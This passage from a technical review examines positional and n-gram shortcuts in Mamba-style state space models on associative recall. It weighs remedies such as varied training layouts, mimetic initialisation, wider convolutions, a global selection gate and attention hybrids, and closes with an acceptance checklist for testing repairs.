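The training data contained runs of undos, and the model was still making errors when training stopped after 100 passes. Whatever exact rule it had learned, the loss from those errors had not been enough to teach it the right one. A fragile rule can therefore persist even when the training data contain exceptions to it, as ordinary text would.

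Zhou used one random seed and did not test a Transformer, so the result may not be specific to state space models. Whether Mamba-2 can represent the right solution is also unproven. Earlier theory shows that two-layer state space models can track nested structure of limited depth, but Zhou only assumes that the theorem covers Mamba-2's simpler decay. If it does not, the model may have failed because it cannot represent the solution, rather than because it learned a shortcut.

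### An experiment that would test the missing link

None of the studies discussed here varies the position or wording of answers in pretraining text and then measures retrieval on unseen tasks. Such an experiment would directly test the explanation from You et al.

One could insert short fictional records, such as a device with its maker and serial number, into ordinary pretraining text and place a question about each record later in the same document. Four versions of the text would contain the same records and differ only in layout and wording.

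| | One fixed wording | Many wordings |
|---|---|---|
| **Record always near the start** | Rewards both shortcuts | Rewards a positional shortcut |
| **Record anywhere** | Rewards an n-gram shortcut | Rewards matching |

The distance between record and question must vary equally in all four versions, or the models would differ in how long they had learned to retain information. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the record could begin near token 1 in the fixed versions and anywhere up to about token 1,000 in the others, with the question 250 to 1,000 tokens later in all four. A fifth version without records would show what models learn from ordinary text alone.

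The next step is to train a Mamba model and an attention model on each version, with several seeds, and test them on retrieval tasks that none of the versions contain. FDA and SWDE would be suitable, with the sections of each document reordered so that the answer moves but its wording stays the same.

If shortcuts cause the failures, the Mamba model trained on varied records should do clearly better on these tasks than the one trained on fixed records, especially when the answer is in an unfamiliar position. Attention models trained on the same two sets of records should differ much less. If both Mamba models do equally badly on FDA, these shortcuts are probably not the main cause of failure there. If varied records help Mamba and attention models alike, the improvement reflects better training in general and is little evidence about Mamba specifically.

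A positive result would show that shortcuts learned in pretraining *can* cause failures on unseen tasks. Whether they do so in existing models also depends on how regular ordinary text is, which the fifth version helps test. If the Mamba trained on that version fails in the same places as the one trained on fixed records, it has probably learned a similar rule from ordinary text.

A smaller test, with no training, would be to reorder the sections of the FDA documents and rerun a released Mamba to see whether its accuracy depends on where the answer appears. This would not distinguish a learned shortcut from a built-in bias, but if moving the answer made no difference, a positional shortcut probably would not explain the low score.

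## Removing a shortcut and checking that it is gone

A model learns a shortcut when its training examples allow one and its architecture makes the shortcut easier to learn than matching. A repair can change the examples, the initial weights, or the architecture. The table lists the main options, from the easiest to the most invasive.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts and keys | The training data | Harder training, and fewer unseen layouts left for testing |
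| Different starting weights | The gate, decay, write and read before training | Almost nothing |
| Fixed memory channels | How fast two parts of the state fade | Those two parts can no longer learn their own decay |
| Wider short convolution | How many neighbouring tokens mix before the state update | Some extra weights in every channel |
| Global gate | What the selection gate responds to | Slower training and more memory |
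| Attention layers | The architecture | Memory that grows with the text |

### Varying the training data

The obvious way to remove a positional shortcut is to vary where the pairs appear in the training data. In the experiments of You and colleagues, this helped more than any change to the model. An ordinary Mamba trained on Shuffle scored 78% on Last, while their best modified Mamba trained on Standard scored 42%.

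The comparison favors Shuffle, because Shuffle training puts pairs at all the positions that Last uses. More generally, once the training data includes a kind of variation, a test that uses it no longer presents anything new. If training varies the start of the list and the spacing between pairs, the test needs a different change, such as putting pairs in a part of the sequence that held none during training.

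Removing the n-gram shortcut requires training lists in which some keys share their last token. Random two-token keys almost never do, so ordinary K2V2 gives a model little reason to read the first token. If half the keys in every list had a partner with the same last token, a model that read only the last token would score about 75% on its training data, and the remaining errors would keep pushing it to read the whole key.

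Harder data can also stop a model from learning at all, so it helps only if the model can learn the intended rule. On Boesch and Wee's task with decoy pairs, one in ten left-to-right models succeeded at first, and nine in ten did once the gap before the query grew gradually. Without the short convolution, none of ten models succeeded, even when the gap grew gradually.

### Starting from different weights

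Mimetic initialisation, proposed by Trockman et al., sets the starting weights so that an untrained Mamba layer behaves somewhat like attention. Their code was not public, so You et al. wrote their own version from the paper. The layer starts with almost no decay and a gate of about 1 for every token. The initialisation also sets the matrices that produce the write and the read, $W_B$ and $W_C$, so that $W_C^\top W_B$ is close to the identity.

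Put these values into the earlier formula for the weight of token $j$ in the output at token $i$. The decay factors are all close to 1 and drop out, which leaves

$$\alpha_{ij} \approx x_i^\top W_C^\top W_B\, x_j \approx x_i^\top x_j .$$

The layer therefore starts out weighting each earlier token by its similarity to the current one, regardless of position. Training can still change this.

These starting weights raised the shared-token score by 14 points, to 80.37, but left Last almost unchanged at 16.11. The Standard-trained model's score on Shuffle fell from 22.37 to 20.42, and K4V8 stayed below 5%. You et al. write that the method gives no significant boost, which is fair for the layouts but understates the gain on shared tokens. Their global gate scored only one point higher on the shared-token test, at 81.46, and it needs four million extra weights.

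The two tests may have split because the starting weights favour a full comparison between query and key, which is where an n-gram shortcut goes wrong. A positional shortcut can lie in what the layer writes, and standard training can still produce a gate that writes only the opening tokens. This explanation is a guess, because each version was run only once.

### Making part of the memory permanent

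Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, argue that training squeezes Mamba's decay values, which control how fast the state fades, into a narrow range, so that the model favours recent text. They propose polarization, which fixes one dimension of the decay so that nothing fades and another so that only the current token is kept, while the rest are still learned. They report much better long-context retrieval on associative recall.

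It is unclear whether polarization would help with the shortcuts discussed here. It targets a bias towards recent text, while the Standard-trained Mamba has the opposite bias. A channel whose state never decays also keeps any padding the gate lets in. Polarization could even make a positional rule easier to learn, because a channel that sums a constant input without decay counts tokens exactly. Someone would have to test a polarized model on the moved layouts before recommending polarization for this purpose.

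### Widening the short convolution

If the four-token filter causes the shortcuts, a wider filter should weaken them. You et al. tried a wider filter in their 13.8-million-parameter Mamba, trained on Standard.

| Version | Standard | Last | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-token filter (the default) | 98.94 | 17.48 | 20.81 |
| 8 tokens | 99.60 | 20.09 | 24.37 |
| 16 tokens | 99.57 | 22.93 | 27.10 |
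| 32 tokens | 99.58 | 24.70 | 29.48 |
| Global convolution instead of the filter | 99.03 | 22.70 | 31.56 |
| Default filter plus global gate | 99.33 | 23.21 | 36.33 or 26.33 |

Each doubling of the filter's width adds two to four points on the moved layouts. Widening it from 4 to 32 tokens in the 130M model would add only about a million weights, less than 1% of the total. But most of the loss remains even with the widest filter.

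The last row has two values for Shuffle because the paper reports 36.33 in the main results and the filter comparison, but 26.33 in an appendix table of averages over several seeds. These tables agree to within a tenth of a point on every other score for the gated and ungated 13.8M models, so a mistyped digit is more likely than a bad run, but the paper doesn't show which value is correct. If it is 36.33, the gate beats the 32-token filter on Shuffle by 7 points, but if it is 26.33, the filter beats the gate on both moved layouts.

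### How the global gate works

The main remedy of You and colleagues leaves the short convolution alone and gives the selection gate a second input:

$$\Delta_t = \tau\Big( W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{Conv}_{\text{short}}(X_t)\big) \odot \sigma\big(\mathrm{Conv}_{\text{long}}(X_t)\big) \Big).$$

The calculation runs as follows:

1. The short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. Two learned matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, turn the result into a local score for each channel.
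2. The long convolution takes a weighted sum over a much longer stretch of earlier text. The function σ, called SiLU, turns this sum into a global factor. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from −0.28 to 0.
3. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the local score by the global factor, channel by channel.
4. The function τ, called softplus, is $\ln(1+e^z)$. It turns the product into a positive number, which is the gate value.

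The formula in the 2024 preprint by You and colleagues leaves out the softplus. As written, it would allow a negative gate, which would make the old state grow at each step instead of fading. The published version is the one to use when rebuilding the module.

Some invented numbers show what the global factor can do. The last column assumes $A = -1$.

| Local score | Global factor | Product | Gate Δ | Old state kept |
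|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.05 | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 95% |
| −3 | 2 | −6 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

A global factor of zero leaves the gate half open, not shut. Because the factor cannot fall below −0.28, distant text can strengthen or weaken the local score's effect on the gate but can only weakly reverse it.

"Global" also overstates the reach of the long convolution, which covers a quarter of the sequence in the synthetic tests. The convolution covers only earlier text, so it cannot give the gate information about which key a later query will name. It also weights tokens by their distance, not their content. Near the start of a sequence it has fewer tokens to add up, so its output can reveal the position directly, even in the lowest layer. The formula does not rule out a positional shortcut, and the case for the gate depends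 on its test scores.

### What the gate achieves on the shortcut tests

These are the results at 130 million parameters, in percent, with Pythia as the attention control.

| Test | Mamba | Mamba with global gate | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Standard, tested on Last | 15.44 | 41.97 | 93.75 |
| Trained on Standard, tested on Shuffle | 22.37 | 35.73 | 94.31 |
| Keys that share their last token | 66.01 | 81.46 | 99.99 |
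| K4V8 | below 5 | 80.54 | 99.99 |

The gate weakens the positional shortcut but does not remove it. It closes about a third of the gap between the ordinary Mamba and Pythia on Last, and less than a fifth on Shuffle. The ratio $R$ from the layout tests supports the same conclusion. The gated model keeps 39% of the attainable score on Last and 36% on Shuffle, compared with 11% and 23% for the ordinary Mamba and more than 90% for Pythia.

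Larger models behave similarly. At 370 million parameters, the gate raised accuracy on Last from 18.66% to 30.10% and on Shuffle from 23.62% to 47.52%. At 1.4 billion, Last rose from 21.21% to 32.16% and Shuffle from 26.73% to 48.84%. All these models score at least 99.6% on Standard, so even with the gate they lose more than half their accuracy when the pairs move.

Three further results make it doubtful that access to distant text is what helps. Simply doubling the state gave the 130M model 40.22 on Last, less than two points below the gate. Next, the benefit almost vanishes with other training data. A Last-trained model improved only from 50.24 to 51.88 on Shuffle, whereas a gate that taught Mamba to match keys in general should have helped here too. Finally, in the small model that You and colleagues call Tiny Mamba, the reach of the long convolution made no consistent difference:

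| Reach of the long convolution | Standard | Last | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No global gate | 99.03 | 12.07 | 14.31 |
| 64 tokens | 98.69 | 18.12 | 20.61 |
| 128 tokens | 98.50 | 15.81 | 22.46 |
| 256 tokens | 96.91 | 18.78 | 20.01 |
| 512 tokens | 97.95 | 14.20 | 20.70 |

Every gated version beats the ungated model on the moved layouts, but a 512-token filter does no better than a 64-token one. There is no control that keeps the gate's formula but replaces the long filter with a four-token one. If that version did as well, the improvement would come from the extra multiplication rather than the distant text.

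### K4V8 measures something else

The most quoted result is the jump on K4V8 from below 5% to 80.54%. Whether it shows that the models escaped a shortcut depends on what they trained on, which You and colleagues never state outright. They do write that training and test data have the same construction except in the robustness tests. K4V8 is not one of those tests, which suggests that the models trained on eight-token values. Another result supports this: models trained on one-token values scored 0.00 on two-token values, so a model could hardly produce eight-token values without training on them.

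The K4V8 models therefore almost certainly trained on K4V8 in the Shuffle layout, which is also the test layout. Failure on the training layout is not a sign of a shortcut, so the jump reflects a gain in capability.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because an answer counts only if all eight value tokens are right. If errors were independent, a model scoring 80.54% would get 97% of single tokens right, and one scoring 5% would still get 69% right. The printed example fits this, since the ordinary Mamba produces half of the value correctly before going wrong. Hyena scored 22.51% and RWKV 6.57%, even though both are well behind Mamba on K2V2, so Mamba's score below 5% may have as much to do with training on this task as with its architecture. Measuring accuracy for each value token, over several seeds, would show how much the gate adds.

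### What the gate costs

The gated model does worse on some familiar tasks. Its score falls from 99.95 to 96.62 on K1V1, from 99.96 to 97.27 on K1V2 and from 99.98 to 99.06 on K2V2. You et al. claim in their main text that the gate beats the original Mamba on every task, which the K2V2 scores contradict. In their appendix, they acknowledge the losses and suggest that global information makes the model less sensitive to local detail. The explanation in the preprint is instead that the ordinary model may have an advantage on these tasks because its shortcuts work there.

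The drop on K1V1 may not be real. The paper describes K1V1 as the original MQAR task, the same as Standard, but the gated model scores 99.62 on Standard and 96.62 on K1V1. Either the two tests differ in a way the paper doesn't describe, the runs differ, or this is another wrong digit.

On ordinary text the gains are small. These are the three document tasks from the previous section, for models with 790 million parameters:

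| Task | Mamba | Mamba with global gate | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 6.72 | 8.17 | 62.96 |
| SWDE | 20.43 | 21.78 | 66.14 |
| SQuAD | 26.78 | 30.13 | 28.16 |

On FDA and SWDE, the gate closes about 3% of Mamba's gap to Pythia. This is weak evidence for or against shortcuts being the main cause of Mamba's low scores, because the gate only weakens the positional shortcut even in MQAR. If shortcuts were the main cause and the gate removed them, the gains should be far larger. On general language tests at three model sizes, the gated model did better in 20 of 24 comparisons and worse in four, although You et al. write that it improves all of them.

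Training slows down by 10 to 12% in the 370M and 1.4B models and takes 14 to 18% more GPU memory. Generating text also takes more memory, because a convolution over the last 128 tokens has to store those 128 inputs. In Mamba-130M that is 1,536 × 128 numbers per layer, eight times the size of the recurrent state. A 128-token filter in every channel would have 4.7 million weights, close to the four million that You and colleagues report, so this is probably the size they used. For ordinary text they let the filter cover the whole input. Storage then grows with the length of the text, as they acknowledge in their appendix, although avoiding that growth was the main reason to use a state space model.

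### Adding attention layers

A hybrid model limits this growth to a few attention layers and uses state space layers for the rest. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared hybrids with pure Transformers and pure Mamba models, all with 150 to 160 million parameters. Interleaved hybrids have an attention block after every one to four Mamba blocks. Another kind runs attention and Mamba side by side in each block and learns how to combine them.

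They use two tasks whose names are easily confused with the shortcuts. "N-gram retrieval" is a form of content-based retrieval in which the model gets two tokens from a string and must produce the three that followed them. If the string contains "red fox 7 4 2" and the query is "red fox", the answer is "7 4 2". In "position retrieval", the model gets one token and must report its position, so if "owl" was the third token, the answer is 3. This task requires the model to match the token before it can name the position, whereas a model with a positional shortcut uses position instead of matching.

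The hybrids reached 95% accuracy on n-gram retrieval with about a tenth of the training examples that pure Mamba models needed. Interleaved hybrids with an attention block after every one to three Mamba blocks also learned faster than a Transformer. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids with the most attention layers stayed almost perfect at 400 tokens.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues also repeated the query in several parts of the string, each time with a different continuation, as in the test with four values for one key. The Transformer and the interleaved hybrid chose evenly among the copies. When the query came before the string, Mamba-2 chose the last copy more than 80% of the time, and the side-by-side hybrid also favored it. This position bias is probably not a layout shortcut, because the training queries came from random places. A model that has already read the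 query can overwrite its answer at each new match.

On position retrieval with strings of 200 tokens, the best Transformer, which used rotary encoding, needed roughly 7 million examples to reach 95%. Hybrids needed about 12 million, the same as a Transformer without position encoding, though more frequent attention blocks narrowed the gap. Pure Mamba models did not reach 95% within 20 million examples, whatever their state size. They learned the first and last positions early and the middle ones slowly. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that models with Mamba layers represent neighbouring positions by similar vectors, arranged in a spiral in the pure models, and they suspect that this makes exact positions harder to tell apart.

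At a larger scale, Lahoti and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They compared Mamba-3 alone with a hybrid that had one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. Mamba-3 alone still performed poorly on SWDE and FDA. The hybrid scored 58.5 on SWDE and 65.9 on FDA, ahead of the Transformer's 48.9 and 58.4.

Mamba-3 alone did better on tests that hide a single fact in filler text, and it handled unfamiliar lengths much better than Mamba-2. These tests do not include confusable keys. Mamba-3 still had difficulty with such keys in Rochau's comparison, even though it had 16 to 18% more parameters than his designs.

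Hybrids also have weak points. On three versions of the hidden-fact test with texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, the Mamba-3 hybrid scored 36.2, 9.4 and 8.8. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the activations, raised these scores to 100, 96.0 and 56.8 but lowered the FDA score from 65.9 to 52.4. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive.

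Neither study trained a hybrid on one fixed layout and then moved the pairs, so there is no direct evidence that attention layers remove a positional shortcut. Even if a hybrid passed that test, its attention layers might be doing all the retrieval while its Mamba layers kept the positional shortcut. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers, but testing a claim about the state space layers would require an interchange intervention on each type of layer to find out which supplies the answer.

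### An acceptance checklist

The checklist applies to any of these repairs. The thresholds are suggestions, and whoever runs the tests should choose them before looking at the results. For moved layouts, 0.9 is a reasonable value of $R$ because Pythia exceeds it on both layouts.

| Test to rerun | Held-out perturbation | Control | Accept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout | None | The unrepaired model | The score falls by less than one point |
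| Moved list | An unbroken list at positions that held no pairs in training, shifted by an odd number of tokens | An attention model with the same training data, and the repaired model trained on the moved layout | $R$ is at least 0.9 |
| Spaced pairs | Padding between the pairs, in the same region as in training | The same two models | $R$ is at least 0.9 |
| Confusable keys | 16 pairs, of which 2, 4, 8 or 16 share a first or last token | An attention model, and the floor for reading one token | The score is within five points of attention for both kinds of key |
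| Decoy templates | Separators and random values in the padding, without a key | The same padding without separators | The random values appear as answers no more often than in the control |
| Rebinding | A new value for every key | The floor for guessing among the listed values | The old values score no higher than the floor |
| One key, four values | The same key in four regions | Two copies of the repaired model, trained on Standard and on Last | Both copies prefer the same region, or neither has a preference |
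| Other abilities | Tasks unrelated to recall, and ordinary text | The unrepaired model | Any loss is within the variation between seeds |

The gated Mamba-130M passes the first test on Standard, losing 0.1 points. It fails on moved layouts, even in the easier form that You et al. used, and it is 18 points behind Pythia on shared last tokens.

If the repair adds weights, the comparison should also include a model with the same number of extra weights but without the supposed mechanism. When values have several tokens, the evaluator should not feed the correct earlier tokens back to the model. Rochau's test avoids this, so every part of the value must come from memory.

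Boesch and Wee illustrate the last row well. After adding a short convolution to improve recall, they tested whether their model could still keep track of a series of rearrangements, a task that doesn't involve looking up keys. Over ten seeds, the model did better than it had without the convolution at all four lengths they tried.

The unrepaired model should get the same learning-rate search as the repaired one. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, tuning both versions shrank the benefit of that convolution on 32 pairs from 0.47 to 0.13. Each version also needs about ten seeds. If one of ten unrepaired models passes and seven of ten repaired ones do, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. If only five repaired models pass, the figure is 14%, and the repair needs more runs before anyone can accept it.
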